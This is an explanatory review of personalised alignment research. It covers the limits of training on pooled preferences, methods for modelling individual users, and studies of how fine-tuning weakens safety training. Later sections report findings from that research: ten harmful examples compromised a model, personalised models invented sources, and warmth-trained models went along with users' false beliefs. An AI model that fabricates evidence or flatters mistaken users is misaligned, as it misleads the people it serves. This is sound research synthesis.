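At β = 1 the policy exactly matches the split in the population, which the previous section called distributional alignment. Yet it gives 42% of users the wrong reply, because the reply a user gets doesn't depend on what that user wants. At β = 0.1 the policy does better on average because it gives nearly everyone the reply the majority prefers, including users in the minority.

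No setting of β can do better than 70%. If s is the share of direct replies, a random user gets the preferred reply with probability:

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

This reaches its maximum of 0.7 when s = 1. The same reasoning works for any number of replies, so a policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy no more users, on average, than the most widely accepted reply does.

That ceiling isn't always low. Suppose 95% of users were happy with a third reply that gave the direct answer first and added one sentence of caution. A single policy could satisfy all of them by always giving that reply. Skilled writers often find such compromises, and a developer may do more good by training a model to find them than by tailoring replies. But some preferences are incompatible. The same reply can't satisfy both a user who wants it to sound human and one who doesn't, and someone who wants a bare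 answer won't be happy with an added warning.

### What pooled comparisons hide

The 70/30 example counts every satisfied user equally, but some people have much more at stake than others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students. If the company trains on their comparisons, the assistant will mention the grants less. This makes the replies slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

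Suppose 80 of 100 students each gain 1 point of benefit when the assistant leaves out the grants, and the other 20 each gain 10 points when it mentions them. Mentioning the grants is better overall, by 200 points to 80. But a comparison records only which reply a person chose, so the reward model learns from an 80–20 split in favour of leaving them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call information like family income *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that standard training ranks replies by their Borda count when there is hidden context. A reply's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

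This ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose the replies to the fasting question are a frank answer (A), a careful general answer (B) and a refusal (C). Of all users, 51% rank them A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. The chances of winning each comparison are:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frank | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B, careful | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
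| C, refusal | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest average, so the reward model scores B highest.

This result could be sensible. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 49% of users rank A last. If those users strongly dislike the frank answer, B is the better compromise. But the training data don't show how strongly anyone feels, so the method favors B without evidence that it is the better compromise.

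The ranking also depends on which other replies are compared. If the developer removes the refusal, A beats B by 51% to 49% and gets the higher score, although no user's preferences have changed. In practice, developers usually compare model-generated replies, so the pairs are not uniformly random and the Borda result holds only approximately. The winner may then depend partly on which replies the model tends to produce.

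Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 51% who favour A claim to rank the replies A, C, B. A then comes first with an average of 51%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 49%. Paid annotators rarely have much reason to do this, but organised users might if a company trained on their feedback.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy: estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria without prior information about it. When the researchers penalised replies with a wide range of scores, the preference model favoured jailbroken replies much less often. A developer can use a wide range as a sign that a reply is disputed, but can't tell from it which users want the reply.

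### The limits in theory

Two theoretical results describe what can go wrong when developers train on pooled comparisons. The first comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which divides the population into groups with different preferences. It shows that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the 70/30 example, this average gives the direct reply a 70% chance of winning. The actual probability is 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority, so the average is off by 30 points for the majority and 70 points for the minority.

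They then compare the policy trained on this average with the best policy for one group, and score both using that group's own reward, including the KL penalty. The difference, which they call the alignment gap, satisfies:

gap ≥ k · ε · (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and k combines constants that depend on the model and the features it uses to score replies. The bound increases as the group gets smaller, as its preferences get more distinctive, and as β decreases.

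Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It means that one reward can't be ideal for every group, but the loss need not be large. With unfavourable constants, the guaranteed gap could be tiny. The theorem also requires ε to be positive, so the group must differ from some other group by more than any third group does, and not every minority meets that condition.

In their experiment, most of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. A single policy could have written reviews that were both short and positive, so in this case the problem was the pooled reward rather than the use of one policy for everybody.

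Their alternative is to infer the groups from the data, learn a reward for each, and train the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. This should help when a good compromise exists, as with the film reviews. In the 70/30 example there isn't one, so the method would give each group its preferred reply half the time. That is more equal, but the average user would do worse than under any of the pooled policies in the earlier table.

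The second result, from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), concerns how far pooled training can fall short of the best possible single policy. The paper uses a measure from voting theory called *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any permitted policy could give users to the average benefit of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 1 means that training always does as well as the best permitted policy, and a distortion of 5 means that users could end up with only a fifth of the benefit available.

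In the model, each user has their own scores for the replies and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The size of the possible loss depends on how decisive people are, written here as t rather than the paper's β to avoid confusion with the KL penalty. When t is large, people almost always choose the reply they like better, even if they like it only slightly more. Their choices then reveal very little about how strong their preferences are, as in the Pell Grant example.

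Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee. It looks for a policy whose replies people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Its distortion is (1/2 + o(1)) · t, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as t grows. Ignoring that term, the worst-case distortion at t = 10 is about 5. No method that learns only from people's comparisons of replies can guarantee lower distortion.

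Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a worse guarantee than Nash learning. Its distortion is higher when there is no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, and can be exponentially higher when there is one, which is closer to real training. If the developer doesn't draw the compared pairs independently from one distribution, the distortion has no upper bound.

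These are worst cases, built from populations chosen to make the method fail. Gölz and colleagues say it is still unknown how bad the distortion is when the compared replies come from the starting policy, which is the most realistic case. The results are a good reason to collect better data, but they don't show that current assistants fail to provide most of the benefit they could.

Distortion is also separate from the 70% ceiling. It measures the loss from choosing the wrong single policy, whereas the ceiling applies even to the best one. A developer could reduce distortion by asking people how strongly they feel, but a single policy still could not give two users different replies to the same words.

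### What changes when the policy can see the user

A model can get past the ceiling only if the training data records who made each judgement, or something relevant about them, and the model receives similar information when it answers. In the 70/30 example, the comparisons from the two types of user then no longer conflict. The model can learn to give direct replies to one type and cautious replies to the other, which satisfies everyone.

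Real information about users is less reliable than that. Suppose a profile identifies each user's type correctly 80% of the time. A model that always follows the profile gives 80% of users the reply they want, compared with at most 70% without it. But if the profile is right only 65% of the time, the model would do better to ignore it and always give the direct reply, which satisfies 70%. In this example, following the profile helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time.

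That threshold treats both mistakes as equally bad. If an unwanted direct reply does much more harm than an unwanted cautious one, even a weak sign that someone wants caution could justify changing the reply.

A developer can still learn from many users at once. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a common design in which all users share one set of features but each user weighs them differently:

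R(x, y, i) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing a reply, such as its length and how many warnings it contains. The list λᵢ holds user i's weights for those features, and the dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. For example, if the athlete gives detail a weight of 2 and warnings a weight of −1, a reply with 3 units of detail and 1 warning scores 5. The model has to learn both the shared features and each user's weights from users' choices.

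A model can more easily learn to judge detail and warnings separately when some users care mostly about detail and others mostly about warnings. If everyone weighed the two in the same proportion, their choices would reveal only the combination. Once the model has learned to judge each feature, it can use what it learned from one person's choices to serve another. This requires the developer to know who made each choice, because the users' disagreement would otherwise be noise in a pooled dataset.

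Kang formalizes this by requiring users' weights to vary enough to reveal every difference between replies that could change which reply is best for someone. A simpler sufficient condition is that the weights vary in every direction of the feature space, so that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

The theorem measures success by regret, the difference in a user's own score between their best reply and the one the model ranks first. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The paper therefore calls user diversity necessary and sufficient for this fast learning. Slower learning can still succeed, because the average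 regret per interaction shrinks towards zero when total regret grows only logarithmically.

The claim that diversity is necessary needs some caution. The theorem also assumes a closed and bounded set of candidate models, and a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best replies. Because of that gap, any two of those models with nearly the same user weights and predicted scores must recommend the same replies. This seems to rule out the situation in which diversity fails, so the slow case may never arise under the paper's assumptions. Kang's result for learning from stored data is consistent with this, because it reaches the fast rate from those two assumptions alone. The work therefore supports the idea that a diverse group of known users is enough for fast learning better than it supports the idea that diversity is necessary.

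It is also some way from practical use. The theorem covers a fixed set of users who keep coming back, so it offers no guarantee for someone who has just signed up. All the tests were simulations. In the main one, ten artificial users made choices over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 each, although the total regret had levelled off before the halfway point. Few real people will ever compare that many replies. Results so far are mixed on how well personalised reward models do with the much smaller amounts of data that people actually provide.

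Despite these difficulties, the 70% ceiling results from giving every user the same probabilities, however the developer set them, and not from fine-tuning. A base model with no safety training would face the same ceiling if its only input were the request, but the ceiling would not apply to a model fine-tuned on both the request and reliable information about the user.

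## How can a model learn what a particular user wants?

To serve different users better than a single policy can, a developer has to store information about each user where the model can use it. The developer could store it in a separate set of weights, a short list of numbers, the prompt, or a program that chooses between models. This choice largely determines how much a new user has to reveal before the replies improve and how much the system costs to run.

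| Where the information sits | What a new user has to supply | What changes for that user |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model | Many comparisons | A whole model, or a set of added weights |
| A learned user vector | Comparisons, followed by more training | The vector |
| A latent variable | A few comparisons | Only the variable, which the system computes |
| A meta-learned reward model | A few comparisons | A few weights, or only the input |
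| The prompt | Written preferences or past conversations | Only the input |
| A router | A profile or some recorded choices | Which model or adapter answers |

Most research on the first four is about reward models. A personalised reward model only scores replies, so the developer still has to train a policy on its scores or use them to pick from several replies that an ordinary assistant has written. *FleetPilot* (2026) points out that picking can't produce anything better than the best candidate, and that each extra candidate takes more computation to write and score.

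### Separate models and user vectors

The most direct method is to train one reward model per user on that user's comparisons alone. Other people's tastes can't distort the model, but this method needs a lot of data from each person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Adapts to Any* that a model trained on only a few comparisons will overfit, memorising those choices without learning the taste behind them.

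A cheaper option is to train one reward model for everybody and put the user's account number in its input. The number means nothing at first, but training can link it to the choices that user made. A 2024 method called Personalized RM replaces the number with a learned vector. As Dong and colleagues describe it, training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

−α · log P(a preferred to b | x, u) − (1 − α) · log P(a preferred to b | x, u₀)

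Here a is the reply that user u chose, b is the one they rejected, and u₀ is a generic user shared by everyone. The developer sets α between 0, which gives ordinary pooled training, and 1, where the model learns only about individuals. At values in between, each choice teaches the model about both that person and people in general, so someone with few recorded choices still benefits from everyone else's.

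A vector takes far less storage than a separate model. But a new user doesn't have one, and the developer has to run more training to produce it. Until then, the system could use the generic user's scores, which brings back the problem of treating everyone alike.

A user vector can also act directly on the assistant. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that looks at the corrections and revision requests a user makes in conversation, works out how each session's feedback would shift the model's activations, and averages those shifts into a vector, v. When the user asks something new, the system replaces the activations h with:

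h + c · v

The number c sets the strength of the effect. The model's weights stay frozen and the prompt doesn't get longer, so each user takes very little compute. However, the tests used simulated users and a judging model, and real corrections are harder to interpret. Someone who writes "shorter, please" may want all replies to be short or may just be reading on a phone at the time.

### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

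Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids retraining for each new user. An encoder takes some of a user's comparisons and estimates a latent variable z, which is a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. A reward model then scores replies given z. Developers train the encoder and reward model together on comparisons from many users. For a new user, they only have to run the encoder on a few of that user's comparisons.

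A few choices between replies could be enough to show what a user wants. Suppose 70% of users want direct replies, 30% want cautious ones, and everyone picks the type they prefer 80% of the time. Before a new user has chosen anything, the chance that they want caution is 30%. Each cautious choice multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the chance rises to 63% after one, 87% after two and 96% after three.

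Real tastes differ in many more ways than this, and one comparison often involves several of them. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, but three choices made by a user during the same bad evening are not.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical limits of VPL. Developers need to know which annotator made each training comparison, and every new user has to answer a fixed number of questions. Training can also suffer from *posterior collapse*, in which the reward model learns to ignore z and gives everyone the same scores again. Kalra and colleagues propose a competing method, but they cite earlier work that found this collapse and report seeing it in their own experiments.

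### Learning how to adapt

Meta-learning treats each user as a separate small task and trains a system to do well on new tasks after seeing a few examples. Group preference optimisation (GPO) does this by adding a small network to a language model. The network takes embeddings of a user's past comparisons and predicts that user's preferences in new ones. Because it is trained on many users, it can make predictions for a new user from their examples alone, without any change to its weights. Long examples also take little compute to process because the network uses embeddings instead of full text.

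Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, changes only a few weights for each user. As in Kang's theorem, the reward gives each user their own weights for features that all users share, here called base functions. Cai and colleagues concentrate on finding a good starting point for these weights. They divide each training user's comparisons into two sets. Starting from common weights, the system takes a few learning steps on one set to fit the user and checks its predictions on the other. It then changes the common starting weights and the base functions so that the same few steps would have worked better. Short training succeeds from the resulting starting point, which may not be the one that suits the average user best without any training.

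Suppose there are two base functions, one for detail and one for warnings, and both weights start at 0.5. A new user compares reply A, with 3 units of detail and 1 of warnings, and reply B, with 1 of detail and 3 of warnings. Both replies score 2, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. The user picks A. With a step size of 0.2, one learning step moves the weights to 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for warnings. A now scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being picked.

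Only the weights have to change, so adapting to a new user is fast and takes few resources. But the system can't represent a preference that none of its base functions measures. For example, if none of them measures whether a reply sounds human, the system can't adapt to a user who cares about that, whatever the weights are.

Cai and colleagues also give extra weight in training to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that it doesn't neglect unusual people in favour of the majority. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones. But the model may predict a user badly because their tastes are unusual or because their answers are inconsistent, as many of the repeated ratings in PRISM were. Some of the extra weight could therefore go to noise.

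### Learning from anonymous comparisons

For most of these methods, developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person. A company may not have that information, perhaps because it removed names to protect privacy. Kalra and colleagues show that the training data doesn't need to include it, as long as each new user answers some questions.

P3L first represents each option in a comparison as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option's numbers from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. If some people want speed and others dislike it, for example, the differences point both ways on speed, whereas they would nearly all point the same way if everyone agreed. This spread is visible even when the data don't identify the users. The method keeps both ends of every direction,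 since a user could favour either.

To fit a new user, the system measures how well each direction, wᵢ, predicts their answers. Its weight is proportional to:

exp(average of log sigmoid(wᵢ · d))

Here d is the chosen option's numbers minus the rejected option's, and the average runs over the user's answers. The formula uses an average, so the user can answer five questions or fifty. The weighted sum of the directions is the user's reward, and reinforcement learning then uses it to train a policy for that user.

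One weakness is that users' choices can vary a lot along a direction either because people disagree about it or because nobody cares about it. For example, if users pick at random between replies with and without headings, headings will look like a major source of variation. The model has to distinguish these two cases using the new user's answers, which is harder when there are few of them.

The experiments covered simulated control tasks, including driving on a highway and moving a robot arm, where the competing goals were explicit. Kalra and colleagues credit the idea to work by Luo and colleagues (2025) on language reward models. That work mainly tested how accurately the models predicted preferences, and good predictions don't guarantee that a policy trained on them will behave as the user wants. These results therefore don't show that the full method would work for an assistant.

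*MiCRo* (2025) also doesn't need detailed labels, but it works on language preferences. It learns a mixture of several kinds of preference from ordinary comparisons, then uses a small amount of extra supervision to adjust the weight of each kind to the context.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Researchers usually test a new method on data they chose themselves, so the published results are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues ran existing methods on the same three datasets. They count eight methods but describe only seven: pooled training, individual reward models, account numbers, Personalized RM, VPL, GPO and retrieval, which puts a user's past choices in the prompt. The reward models all started from LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, so the accuracies are out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative.

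| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 81–87% |

The personas in P-SOUPS have deliberately opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Only the Reddit dataset has human users.

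The last column shows how much personalisation could achieve. A pooled model that predicted the majority vote perfectly would be right about a P-SOUPS user at most 59% of the time. P-SOUPS users are simulated and never contradict themselves, so a perfect personal model would reach 100%. For the Reddit annotators, a pooled model could reach 81% to 87%. If people are consistent at most about 90% of the time, personalisation can add only 3 to 9 points.

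The results followed this pattern. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the Reddit summaries, every method except retrieval did about equally well, including pooled training. Personalized RM was the most accurate on all three datasets, but it beat individual reward models by at most 6%. A developer with plenty of data from each user therefore gains little accuracy from the more complicated method, but saves a lot of storage.

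Neither account numbers nor GPO enabled models to learn the conflicting preferences in P-SOUPS, and more training data didn't help. Including user information in the input is evidently not enough if the method can't use it well.

The averages also hid the results for one simulated user in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. Pooled training served this user badly, as the theory of pooled preferences would suggest. A model that perfectly predicted the majority's choices would be less accurate for this user than a coin toss. Individual reward models captured the user's preferences well. Personalized RM had a better average but captured them only partly, probably because the generic-user term in its training pulls its predictions for every user towards the majority. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose Personalized RM, even though it served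 this user worse.

### How many comparisons a new user needs

Dong and colleagues also tested new users from Personal-LLM who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. GPO came close to the accuracy of individual reward models trained on the full 100,000 comparisons. It clearly beat two simpler approaches: briefly fine-tuning the pooled reward model on the new user's choices, and borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user. Borrowing was only slightly better than pooled training, so two people who agree on most things may still differ in ways that matter.

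This is encouraging, because many people might answer 30 questions and few would answer thousands. But Personal-LLM creates new users by blending the reward models that stand in for its existing users. A blend is probably easier to fit than a real newcomer, whose tastes may differ from any in the training data. GPO's failure on P-SOUPS is another reason for caution, since the same method can do very well on one set of simulated users and fail on another.

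### The personalisation tax

Training a reward model on one user's preferences can make it worse at judgements unrelated to those preferences. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which one is known to be better. Accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts fell by as much as 20%. They call this decline the *personalisation tax*.

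The cause is probably similar to the problem with narrow fine-tuning, because comparing a simple explanation with an expert one doesn't show a model whether to refuse a dangerous request. The generic-user term in Personalized RM might provide some protection, but Dong and colleagues measured the tax only on individual reward models.

Safety and reasoning scores fell after fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM but stayed about the same after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries. Fine-tuning on the Reddit annotators' choices also did little to improve predictions of those choices. The model had hardly anything personal to learn, so it may have changed less. The result therefore doesn't show that real users are safer to learn from than simulated ones, and this dataset can't show how learning from real people who strongly disagree would affect safety and reasoning.

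The effect of a worse reward model on replies also depends on how a developer uses it. Suppose the reward model sometimes wrongly prefers the harmful reply in a pair. If a developer uses it to choose among five replies from a safety-trained assistant, most sets of five will contain no harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy could learn to produce the harmful replies that the reward model overrates. The experiment didn't measure any replies to users, so the 20% figure is best read as a warning about the reward model alone.

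### Putting preferences in the prompt

Writing the user's preferences into the prompt needs no training. A new user can type two sentences about what they want, and the system can use them immediately. Users can also read their profile and correct an entry such as "prefers blunt answers", which they couldn't do if their preferences were stored as a vector. The drawback is that every request needs a longer input.

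Dong and colleagues tested this approach by retrieving the three past comparisons most similar to the new request, adding them to the prompt, and asking the language model which reply the user would prefer. It did worst of the approaches they tested, with accuracy close to chance. They suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to pick up subtle preferences from examples, so the result is little evidence of how newer models would do.

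Evidence from 2026 is more favourable but still mixed. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tested whether models could apply a user's preferences about how to do one task to a different task. Including the user's full history raised the preference score by 0.204 points (95% confidence interval 0.143 to 0.269) compared with giving the model only the new request. This gain is substantial given that mem0, an external memory system, scored between 0.49 and 1.06, depending on the model.

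The full history also made models more likely to fabricate evidence. For example, a model that learns that a user always wants sources might invent one when it has none. Distilling the history into a list of firm instructions carried the same risk. A larger share of tasks also failed with this method, 18.9% compared with 15.2%, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers wrote the preferences as conditions instead, models sometimes failed to apply them when they should have. The mem0 system gave no consistent improvement.

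A user's preference can be uncertain or out of date. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested eight models in five languages on established, uncertain and revised preferences. An assistant should act on an established preference, but it may need to check an uncertain one and stop using one that the user has changed. Giving the models a perfect record of the user's preference history had almost no effect on how well they did this.

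Other kinds of prompting mostly reduced one kind of error but increased another. Adding worked examples improved one score by 4.7% for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4% for established ones. The models had become more cautious in general instead of learning when to be cautious. Someone who has said ten times that they want blunt answers would find this annoying, while the person in recovery, whose wishes change from day to day, might be better off.

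### Choosing between models

A *router* is a program that decides which model should answer a request. The user information can stay in the router, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the models. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), the router chooses among adapters, each trained to behave in a particular way. The researchers arranged the adapters in contrasting pairs, froze them, and trained the router to pick at most one from each pair using evidence in the context. If one pair is for blunt and gentle replies and another is for short and long ones, the four adapters can serve users who want any of the four combinations.

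*GMTRouter* (2025) addresses the shortage of data from each user. It builds a graph that connects users, models, requests and replies, including those from multi-turn conversations. A user with only a few recorded choices is still connected to the models they used and, through those models, to other users.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimated how much such routing could help. The baseline sent every request to the model with the highest average score across users. A router that used only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, while one that used both the prompt and the user's preferences reached 65%. A router no better than the baseline would get 50%, so information about the user accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained.

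These routers chose among finished replies, so every model had to answer every request. Picking a model in advance would avoid most of that computation, but it performed worse because the router had to predict what each model would write. Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt did about as well as personalised routing, and combining the two did better still. The prompt alone needs only one reply, so it looks like the better place for most developers to start.

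### What a predicted win rate leaves out

A predicted win rate comes from a formula, not from users choosing between the replies. Zervas estimated each user's preferences, then used the estimates to calculate how often the user would favour the router's choice. Any error in the estimates can therefore affect the result.

The error may even make the router look better than it is. Suppose a user likes two replies equally, but the estimate happens to put one of them 0.6 points ahead. A router that relies on this estimate picks that reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same estimate then gives a predicted win rate of 65%, when the true rate is 50%. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing replies with estimates from one set of data and grading them with estimates from another, but only the users can confirm that they prefer the result.

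The average also doesn't show how the benefit is distributed. A win rate of 65% could mean 65% for everyone, or 80% for half the users and 50%, which is no improvement, for the rest. A reply can also win without being correct. The personalised router chose models with lower average benchmark scores, which Zervas takes as a sign that benchmarks miss what individuals value. That may be right for tone and format, but on a medical question a user could prefer a reply partly because it leaves out something they didn't want to hear.

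### Tests with real users

Much of the other recent work uses simulated users, which makes experiments inexpensive and lets researchers check the answers exactly. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) used other language models to simulate the users. The same model supplied the training feedback and judged the final replies. The new method's win rates were 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher than those of XPO, a comparison method. This shows that a system can adapt to another model's preferences, which are probably more consistent than a person's.

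*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) compared a router that learned about three simulated users separately with one that pooled them. Both kept satisfaction above the required level, but the separate learner cost less. Personalisation can therefore save money even when it doesn't make users more satisfied, for example by sending a request to a cheaper model when its answer would satisfy that particular user.

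*LLMRouter* (2026) reports evidence from people who used its routing system through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Users saw two replies in random order and marked one as better or declared a tie. The researchers then checked how often each router matched users' choices in sessions kept out of training.

| Way of choosing a model | Agreement with users' choices |
|---|---|
| SVMRouter | 77.1% |
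| Hybrid LLM | 73.7% |
| GMTRouter | 70.7% |
| Always the smallest model | 55.1% |
| MFRouter | 51.7% |
| Always the largest model | 41.5% |

Several routers predicted these users' choices much better than a fixed rule did, and always choosing the largest model was the worst option. But GMTRouter, built for personalised routing, did worse than SVMRouter, which is based on a standard type of classifier. A router designed for personalisation doesn't necessarily predict real users' choices better, especially when each user has supplied little data.

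Agreement with held-out choices is also a short-term measure. A user's tastes may change within six months, and a system that keeps giving them what they used to like gives them few chances to show it. Someone who once asked for short answers might never see the longer one they would now prefer. A developer could detect this by randomly assigning people to personalised or ordinary replies for several months, occasionally showing both groups both kinds without labels, and checking the replies for accuracy as well as popularity. None of the results above comes from such a trial. Companies whose assistants already remember their users are best placed to run one, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

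## Does personalisation weaken safety training?

A personalised assistant usually starts from a model that has already had safety training. Personalisation can weaken that training by changing the model's weights, if the developer trains it further on a user's data, or its input, if the developer adds a profile or memories to the prompt. Some products may do both. In their survey *Personalization Meets Safety*, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for analysing personalisation techniques one at a time, which leaves little evidence on how the effects combine.

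### Further training on harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless instructions could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday requests and answers, increased harmful replies across eleven categories. In a deliberate attack, ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise GPT-3.5.

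Later open models have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three 2024 models on school maths problems or database queries, then gave them malicious instructions. The table shows harmful-response rates before this training and after 20 epochs (complete passes through the data).

| Model | Before | After maths | After database queries |
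|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

Twenty epochs is a lot of training, but Llama's rates had already reached 7.6% and 28.5% after five. Training on database queries may not be worse for safety than training on maths. The database dataset had eight to ten times as many examples, so training on it changed the weights many more times.

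Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a much smaller effect with the same Llama model and the same maths problems. They argue that safety researchers often choose settings such as the number of epochs arbitrarily, whereas someone building a product would choose the settings that work best for the task. They therefore fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, kept the most accurate version of each, and tested it on 1,840 harmful questions. These are the harmful-response rates:

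| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, multiple choice | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are small, and Qwen 4B became safer on three of the four tasks. The two very high rates are probably mostly false alarms. Models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter often answered harmful questions the same way, and the judging model marked many of these replies as unsafe. A reply of "C" shows that the model has lost the ability to answer properly, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

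No single figure describes how much harmless training weakens safety, because the result also depends on which harmful questions are used to test the model. After maths training, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another. Zhang and colleagues used different questions, a different judge and different training settings, and any of these could explain why they found a larger effect.

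### How much the training objective matters

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same tasks, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO, a KL penalty and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly request bad behaviour, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the request and not produce it otherwise. The researchers then tried five well-known jailbreaks on the trained models.

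After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of training method made little difference to safety. With more training, the methods' results diverged. After 800,000 tokens of maths, Llama-3.1-8B trained with ORPO gave harmful answers to 8.7% of the jailbreak prompts and solved 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, it gave harmful answers to 9.3% of the prompts and solved 73.5% of the problems. A developer who looked only at safety would choose ORPO and get a model that was 0.6 points safer but much weaker at maths.

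Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and DPO are consistently riskier than the other methods, but their averages across training budgets don't support this. On maths, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest harmful-response rate, 8.5%, while the KL penalty, which they count among the safer methods, had the highest, 11.5%. On each of the other three tasks, the six averages were within 1.6 points of each other, with overlapping error margins. Averages could hide differences that appear only after long training. But DPO and ORPO also used pairs of safe and unsafe replies, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

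The result for small amounts of training is the most relevant to personalisation. Thirty comparisons, each between two replies of 400 tokens, come to 24,000 tokens, which is close to the smallest amount used in the experiment. Training on one person's harmless choices may therefore do little damage to safety training unless the developer repeats the data many times. None of these experiments tested this directly, because they all trained models on tasks rather than on an identifiable user's preferences. The closest evidence is the personalisation tax, which Dong and colleagues measured in reward models.

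### Training for warmth

Users may prefer warm replies, but training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the results, including GPT-4o. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

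Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also increased errors, but less strongly and less consistently than warmth training did. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem.

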